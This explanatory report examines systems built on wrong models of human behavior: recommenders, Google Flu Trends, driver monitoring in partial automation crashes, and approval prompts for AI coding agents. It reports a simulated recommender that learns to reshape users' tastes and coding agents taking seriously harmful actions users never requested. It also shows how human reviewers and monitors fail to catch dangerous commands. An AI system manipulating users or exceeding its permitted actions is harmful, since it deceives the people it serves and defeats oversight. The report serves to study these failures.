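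To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a list of items for a simulated user. The network predicts the user's choice, the researchers add that choice to the history, and the process repeats. This forecasts how tastes would change under a system that no real person has used.

A forecast doesn't show which changes are bad, since people's tastes also develop without interference. Carroll and colleagues therefore score each chosen item against the user's tastes at that moment, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They train the recommender on the sum of the three scores. A system that reshapes its users can do well on the first score but will usually do badly on the other two.

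The table gives the average totals in their simulation when the researchers used the simulated users' true behavior instead of the network's estimate.

| Tastes used for scoring | Maximizes the next choice | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

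Planning ahead raised engagement, but it left users with items that had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty largely corrected this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which a company would probably notice. When the network's estimates replaced the true behavior, the policies ranked in the same order, although the estimates made the unpenalized system look less harmful than it was.

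The experiment used an environment where certain tastes made users more predictable, so the recommender could perform better by shifting users toward those tastes. It shows that this incentive can lead a recommender to change what users like, but not that this happens in any deployed system. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Using a random feed as the standard for how tastes develop naturally is also debatable, because a random feed influences people too.

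### How much feeds change opinions

The feed experiments by Guess, Gauthier, Stray and their respective colleagues found only small or statistically insignificant effects on political attitudes over periods of up to six months. These results give little support to the popular and much stronger claim that recommendation algorithms make people politically extreme.

These results make it unlikely that ranking alone causes large changes in most people's politics that a different feed would undo within months. They are weaker evidence about lasting effects, because participants in such experiments have often used an algorithmic feed for years and may still follow accounts they found through it. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm *on* caused a conservative shift large enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile.

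The experiments also changed feeds for only a small share of each platform's users. Politicians and other creators kept writing posts to suit the algorithm everyone else had, and participants in both groups saw those posts. If ranking by engagement makes public debate angrier for everybody, comparing the two groups will miss most of that effect. The average effect can also be small even when a few people change a lot.

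Other evidence concerns what people see or consume, which may not affect what they believe. Barlacchi and colleagues cite 2020 research that found chains of recommendations leading to more extreme content, as well as studies in which real listeners' music became less varied over time. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. But it is hard to separate people's choices from the algorithm's influence, because those choices may reflect what the algorithm showed them earlier.

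Ranking does have some effect, as the experiment with hostile partisan posts on X showed. The best-supported view is that the average effect over a few months is small and depends on what the feed promotes. No experiment has yet tested how a decade of exposure affects a whole society.

### Users who train their feeds

People also change their behavior deliberately when they know a system is learning from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a music player built for the study. They told some participants that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, told others that it learned from listening time, and gave the rest no details. The player worked the same way for everyone. Participants in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the second.

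People who heard about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people who heard nothing, although their instructions never mentioned those buttons. This makes it less likely that participants were simply doing what the instructions seemed to request. The researchers had also told half of all participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and this group gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than the other half.

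Many participants described doing similar things at home. One avoided liking songs for fear of a feed full of similar artists. Another hated a Blink-182 song but clicked "like" on it anyway to get more punk. Cen and colleagues estimate that about 47% of participants clearly adapted their behavior outside the study. They had ChatGPT classify written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied so much (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points) that the figure is only a rough guide.

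On a platform, the same click can therefore have different meanings under different algorithms. If a new ranking gets more likes than the old one, users may prefer it, or they may be trying harder to correct it.

Some users also try to steer other people's feeds. In a survey of 100 people in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, for that purpose. Some users organize campaigns, such as TikTok readers who promote books by marginalized authors. The paper models a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in people's ratings, so it may miss a minority's tastes entirely and recommend popular items to that group instead. If enough majority users rate a niche item highly, the system detects the pattern and the minority gets better recommendations. If those users exaggerate their ratings too much, the system wrongly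 treats them as members of the minority.

The researchers also simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. In the simulation, 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers added interactions with ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for the readers of those books improved significantly, and overall accuracy fell very little. But the campaign required an unusual amount of cooperation, and people with worse motives could use the same method to promote something nobody wants.

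### Google Flu Trends

A system that makes no recommendations can also fail by assuming that behavior keeps its meaning. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published such figures, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers found search terms whose frequency had risen and fallen with the CDC's numbers, and assumed that relationship would continue.

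Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 outbreak of H1N1 flu entirely, according to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, and Google revised the algorithm. The revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to the research paper quoted in BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the service was predicting more than double the CDC's figure for the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

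*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) identified two main causes of Google Flu Trends' errors. Google had searched some 50 million terms for the ones that best fitted 1,152 data points, so some were likely to match by coincidence. Searches for a term that is merely popular in winter will track an ordinary flu season well, but they won't rise with an outbreak in spring. This first cause was a statistical error that would have caused trouble even if people's search habits had never changed.

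The second cause was a wrong model of human behavior. Flu Trends treated searches as a stable sign of illness while another part of Google was changing how people searched. Google kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches and by offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Such features can increase flu searches even when no more people are ill.

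Lazer and colleagues found that Google could have avoided much of the error by adding the CDC's two-week-old figures to the model and recalibrating it regularly. Combining Google's data with the CDC's was substantially more accurate than using either alone. No outside agency measures what a recommender's users really wanted. The closest substitutes are surveys and showing a small share of items at random, and both lose the platform some engagement.

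## Assuming the driver keeps watching the road

Google had weeks to correct Flu Trends, but a driver supervising an automated car has only a few seconds to notice a hazard. In partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its own speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over whenever the system fails. The standards body SAE International classifies this as Level 2 on its automation scale. The driver must do, at highway speed, the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge found people do badly.

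### What the driver has to catch

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules. Its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. BlueCruise keeps the car in the middle of its lane, holds a set speed, and keeps a safe distance from the car in front. On certain mapped highways, drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph.

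The driver has to handle whatever the system misses, which can include a stopped car on a fast road. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped vehicle, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous in traffic. A separate emergency braking system can respond to stopped vehicles, but only when the radar and camera together indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed in conditions such as darkness.

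The cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, so on a dark highway at 70 mph, the design depended on the driver to notice a stopped car. The owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but it doesn't specifically mention this limitation.

### Two crashes in eight days

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. It hit the back of a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. The weather was clear and streetlights lit the road. The Ford's driver had a straight view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds, and a driver further ahead had already changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered away.

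The driver had been using the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The NTSB determined that the probable cause was his failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and traced this to overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. The investigators couldn't establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was probably almost four times the Texas legal limit.

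At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Ford was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius, and both of them died. Again, neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice the legal limit. An image from the cabin camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone.

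In this case, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, probably by the phone. It said the driver was distracted because they relied too much on the automation and misused it. It listed the car's speed and Ford's failure to properly link the automation to the car's speed-limiting system as contributing factors.

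The San Antonio crash was a failure of the human model, because a driver who behaved as the design assumed would very probably have seen the Honda in time to brake or steer. The Philadelphia crash is harder to classify, because someone that drunk, driving that fast, might well have crashed in an ordinary car. Another car had also swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before and may have hidden them until late. Even with a clear view, the driver would have had only about five seconds to see the Elantra at that speed, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver who kept to the limit would probably have had time to react.

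### How the car judged attention

Ford uses a driver monitoring system to check that the driver is paying attention. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, a warning appears on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back, the warnings become more insistent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop.

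This safeguard has its own model of human behavior, in which a driver who has looked towards the windshield within the last five seconds is paying attention. A 0.2-second glance was enough to reset the timer.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver spent four seconds looking at the screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

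People need more than a glimpse to notice something they don't expect. In laboratory research cited by the NTSB, people needed less than half a second of driving footage to spot a sudden hazard when half of the scenes contained one. When only 1% of scenes did, people who saw the footage briefly missed 57% of the hazards. Stopped cars on a quiet highway are probably much rarer than that.

A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), which the NTSB also cites, measured how drivers respond when a hazard appears just after they look back at the road. Drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. They also crashed more often after the longer glances, and had no collisions after the shorter ones. These people were driving manually, so drivers who also had to take over from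 an automated system might do worse.

The system warned the San Antonio driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He must have looked back at the road each time, because otherwise the warnings would have escalated. Then he returned to the screen. The alerts got him to look at the road but not to resume supervising the car.

In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds and classified her, with high confidence, as attentive. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held in his line of sight to the road, and the system recorded him as looking at the road. It measured the direction of his gaze but could not detect what he was looking at.

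It also could not detect that a driver was drunk or sleepy. Ford's separate drowsiness feature looks for irregular steering, so it works only when the driver is steering and is unavailable in the mode that gives a sleepy driver the least to do.

### What the design allowed

The NTSB also criticized four things that Ford's design permitted while BlueCruise was running.

| What the design permitted | Relevance to the two crashes |
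|---|---|
| Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking | Neither driver had, and it did not activate in either crash |
| Drivers could leave off the cruise control feature that follows speed limits | It was off in Philadelphia, judging by the car's speed; its status in San Antonio is unknown |
| Drivers could set that feature to allow 20 mph above the limit | At this setting it would still have allowed 65 mph in Philadelphia |
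| Hands-free driving continued in work zones with reduced limits | The Philadelphia crash happened in one |

These permissions depend on drivers to judge what speed is safe for the automation, as well as what speed is safe for their own driving. To do that, a driver would need to know how well the sensors detect a stationary car at night at a given speed. The NTSB wrote that relying on drivers to understand such limits is "not an effective safety strategy".

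The NTSB approved of Ford's decision to restrict hands-free driving to suitable highways, because the car enforces the restriction instead of relying on drivers to follow it. But a version that requires hands on the wheel works on most roads with lane markings, at up to 113 mph. The NTSB called that speed clearly excessive, although that speed played no part in these crashes. The agency recommended that Ford's new vehicles keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use and apply tighter speed tolerances.

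### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla has two partial automation systems. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, while Full Self-Driving also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving requires constant supervision.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021. It closed the case in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). Investigators set aside about half of the crashes and sorted the remaining 467 into three categories, according to agency findings quoted by InsideEVs.

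Only one of the categories that InsideEVs quotes for the 467 crashes consists of frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to respond, so the total is not a count of crashes caused by inattention. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* gives a narrower count of 78 crashes in which the driver had at least five seconds to avoid the hazard but did not brake or steer. These crashes are the clearest evidence in the case that drivers had stopped supervising. They don't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, which would require comparing crashes per mile on similar roads.

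NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" was inappropriate given how much Autopilot allowed drivers to do. Drivers expected more from Autopilot than it could deliver, and the agency held that this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

In 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads. Tesla acknowledged in its filing with NHTSA that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. When NHTSA closed its first investigation, it announced another into whether the recall had worked.

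Since the recall, Tesla drivers have still stopped supervising at least occasionally. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a September 2026 letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi to the US transportation secretary. The letter cited an NBC News report that identified 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards for situations where the cabin camera can't see the driver properly. The videos suggest that the safeguards don't reliably keep drivers awake, but they don't show how common this is, and some may be staged.

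NHTSA has also opened two investigations into Full Self-Driving that are more about the software than the driver. One began in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes, and covers about 2.9 million vehicles. The other, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million vehicles and concerns whether the system detects its own problems in poor visibility and warns the driver. An attentive driver might prevent many of the resulting crashes, but running a red light is still a software fault.

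### A crash with a different cause

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, the car's driver assistance system. Because he said he was using driver assistance, the crash looked like another case of a driver who had stopped supervising.

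According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data showed that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1.

On this evidence, the crash happened after the driver's pressure on the accelerator had overridden the automation, not because the automation missed a hazard that the driver should have caught. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. If the driver had lost consciousness with a foot on the pedal, the mistaken assumption would be that a pressed accelerator means the driver has decided to take over.

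Crash counts can mix such cases. NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain serious crashes if a partial automation system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so a crash can count even if the driver had just overridden the system. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in NHTSA's records in November, but redactions limit what the public can learn about their causes.

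The records also miss some crashes, because carmakers don't always know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB called. The agency concluded that the database probably doesn't include all crashes involving partial automation.

### How drivers change with use

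A new owner may supervise carefully at first, but drivers take each uneventful trip as evidence that the car can manage. The NTSB describes how people come to trust a system in situations it usually handles well, such as a straight road with little traffic, and then stop paying attention there. Better automation fails less often, so drivers go longer without a reminder that it can fail.

Research on real driving is broadly consistent with this. According to the NTSB, numerous studies have found that drivers are more likely to do other things, such as use a phone, when partial automation is on than when they drive manually. They also look away from the road for longer. Some of this difference may exist because people turn the system on when driving is easy, when they might have used a phone anyway. But Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did these other things considerably more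 with a carmaker's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. That difference is harder to explain by road conditions alone.

Reminders don't seem to establish a lasting habit of keeping hands on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that in everyday driving with a system that requires hands on the wheel, drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. In an earlier Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. But hand position is an imperfect measure of attention, since a driver can watch the road with both hands in their lap.

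Owners also differ greatly in what they think their cars can do. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. Owners who were more comfortable treating their car this way reported doing more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel. The answers are self-reported, and differences in who buys each brand may explain part of the gap between manufacturers.

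The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) showing that drivers can notice a hazard ahead and still fail to act because they expect the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can't correct that expectation, and even perfect tracking wouldn't detect a problem, because the driver is looking at the road.

Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with the automation, although the car then stays less precisely in the middle of the lane. Drivers can feel that the steering is imperfect, which discourages them from relying on it too much. This approach works only in systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allows drivers to make small steering corrections without switching it off, but neither driver in the 2024 crashes was using this feature as intended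 in the moments before the crash.

### The case for holding the driver responsible

Carmakers tell customers that responsibility stays with the driver. Ford's manual says BlueCruise "does not relieve you of your responsibility" to drive with care, and Tesla says both of its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. In Ford's favor, the NTSB found no mechanical defect in either Mach-E, and the available data suggest that both cars drove as Ford designed them to. A person who drives drunk at 27 mph over the limit is plainly at fault, regardless of the car's capabilities.

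But giving drivers a duty doesn't make them likely to perform it. This also limits Ford's argument about false alarms. Cruise control that doesn't brake for every apparent obstacle may well be safer overall, but it depends more on the driver watching the road.

More instruction alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in these two crashes or in the earlier partial automation crashes it investigated. For San Antonio it relied on indirect evidence, including that the driver had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and had shown he knew the system when he spoke to Ford. He could have been familiar with BlueCruise from driving with it and still not have known that it ignored stopped cars when traveling above 65 mph, since the manual didn't specifically say so. Clearer information would be useful, but the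 manual did tell him to watch the road.

In 2025 a federal jury in Florida found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver two-thirds responsible. According to a headline in The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), a judge ordered Tesla to pay $308 million over a fatal Autopilot crash. The figure is probably in Singapore dollars, which would be about US$240 million.

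### What tests and rules require

Euro NCAP, a European organization that rates the safety of new cars, requires eye tracking for its top ratings. Its October 2025 protocol has a stricter model of attention than the 2022 Fords.

| | The Fords in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Must detect a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
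| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
| Phone held in the line of sight | Not detected | Must detect in specified positions |

These rules might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the limit of 10. But if he looked at the road for two full seconds after either warning, the count would have restarted, and the recordings are too incomplete to show whether he did. Each of his last three looks at the screen was shorter than two seconds, so the three-second rule would not have caught them. He had also returned to the screen after two warnings.

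The European Union has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The United States has no such requirement and no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines for in-car devices recommend that no single look away from the road last longer than two seconds, but don't specify how a car should check this. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a standard for driver monitoring and then require carmakers to meet it. NHTSA was still doing research in 2026, when the NTSB made a more detailed request that includes warnings for repeated short glances and the ability to distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it.

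In the meantime, American buyers can consult voluntary ratings. Since 2024 the IIHS has tested how accurately cars track the driver's eyes and head, whether they detect a driver holding a phone-sized object, and how well their safeguards resist tampering. *Consumer Reports* publishes its own ratings, and the two organizations have disagreed about some vehicles. Both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other manufacturers' systems.

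## Assuming the reviewer reads before approving

A driver supervising an automated car has to notice when to step in. Many other AI systems seem to avoid this problem by waiting for a person's approval. A coding agent, which writes and runs programs on its user's computer, displays the command it is about to run and waits for the user to allow it. Hospital software suggests a diagnosis that a doctor can accept or reject. A government official approves a decision that an algorithm recommended.

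The design assumes a reviewer who examines each case, knows enough to judge it and feels free to refuse. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out similar conditions. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), reviewers need access to the relevant information and the authority to override the system without fear of repercussions. An official who must justify every refusal to a manager, but never an approval, isn't free to refuse in this way.

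### The planted command

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

Most prompts are for harmless commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% figure doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

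Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic called it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, they were barely distinguishing the dangerous command from the rest late in a session.

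The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click without reading get there sooner.

Anthropic was also using the figures to argue for a product change, in which an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default. It reported that this check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But it had conceded in an earlier post that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

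Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because a language model graded the harm.

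Many users have given up reviewing at least some commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

### When danger is rare

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are dangerous, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% of them stops about 14 and lets about 86 through. The reviewer answers about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous one they catch, which takes about ten hours at five seconds a prompt.

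| Share of dangerous prompts caught | Caught | Approved by mistake | Prompts answered per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a perfect reader) | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 17% (early in a session) | 17 | 83 | 5,900 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 14 | 86 | 7,400 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 5 | 95 | 20,000 |

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a rate chosen only for illustration, someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, so reviewers learn little from experience that would make them start reading. If dangerous commands are rarer, reviewers see proportionally more prompts for each one they catch. They may also catch a smaller share, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. Every tester encountered a dangerous command within a single session, which is probably more often than most developers do.

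A tool that learns from these approvals could make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An agent that stopped asking about any command its user had approved twenty times would make the same mistake as a feed that assumes people want more of whatever they click.

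### Prompts that a careful reader can't judge

Reading doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

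One such prompt asked permission to run "python3 setup.py". This is a routine way to install software, but it runs whatever code the file contains, and the prompt didn't show that code. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial agents show only a raw command on one line, which gives the reviewer less information than other common formats.

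The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer who read every prompt would have caught most of them. That failure came from assuming that reviewers read the prompts. In the setup.py case, the mistaken assumption was that the reviewer knew enough to judge the command, which even someone who read every word could not do without opening the file.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

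Doctors and officials can usually reject a system's recommendation, and they have their own expertise. They can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it.

A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference materials. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors in three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

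Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. If the 14-point difference arose entirely in the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points in those cases.

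No group worked without AI, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of good advice. A physician who spotted an error and ignored the advice would still have lacked the correct suggestion that the other group received. The trial was also small, and errors in half the cases are probably more than doctors see in practice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for reading mammograms that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. They would presumably have rated more than one in five correctly without any suggestion, so the loss of good advice seems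 unlikely to explain the results. The effect was smaller for very experienced radiologists, who fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Studies differ on how readily clinicians defer to AI. In a pilot experiment, participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations, even though on average they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The paper, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgment and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, which may be why they were more willing to disagree.

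Reviewers can also fail to correct unfair advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions using AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow an AI that was not designed to be fair as one that was. The unit concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

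### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals had a problem like approval fatigue long before coding agents existed. Prescribing software warns doctors about drugs that may interact badly, and doctors can override the warnings. Doctors in different healthcare systems overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, according to research cited in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*.

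Overriding an alert is often the right decision. The same review describes a medical center whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which about 44 (92%) later proved clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and doctors were more accepting of the new version.

At another hospital, doctors' responses depended heavily on the type of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). The name suggests that doctors had little choice about the mandatory alerts, and the reminders mostly covered lower-risk problems, but doctors still went ahead with nearly all the prescriptions that triggered a reminder.

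### Green's critique of oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a human to review the decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot.

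Green's second objection is that such policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject by arguing that an official will catch the errors. When an error gets through, both the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green adds in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

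Green proposes instead that the agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the tool.

A reviewer who catches only 14 dangers in 100 is better than none if the agency would run the system anyway. But Green argues that the promise of review affects whether an agency adopts the system, and a weak reviewer may not make up for the harm of a tool that should never have been in use. How often this happens is hard to measure, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the promise.

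### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

This answers part of Green's objection, because it places duties on the company that designs the system instead of simply requiring a human signature. Another article of the act requires organizations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But awareness is a weak remedy, because the physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI's limits and wrong advice still seems to have misled some of them. Article 14 also doesn't explicitly require a provider to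 measure how many errors its overseers catch, though regulators could read the word "effectively" as requiring some evidence.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The original date for high-risk systems was August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. For high-risk systems that public authorities already use by the date that would otherwise apply, the deadline is August 2, 2030.

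### Asking less often, about larger decisions

Defenders of human review can answer that it works when decisions are few, meaningful and open to challenge. The 39% rejection rate for plans supports them. The same users reject plans 13 times as often as single commands, so they don't approve everything they are shown. A plan describes the work in terms the user understands, and rejecting it early is an easy way to change direction.

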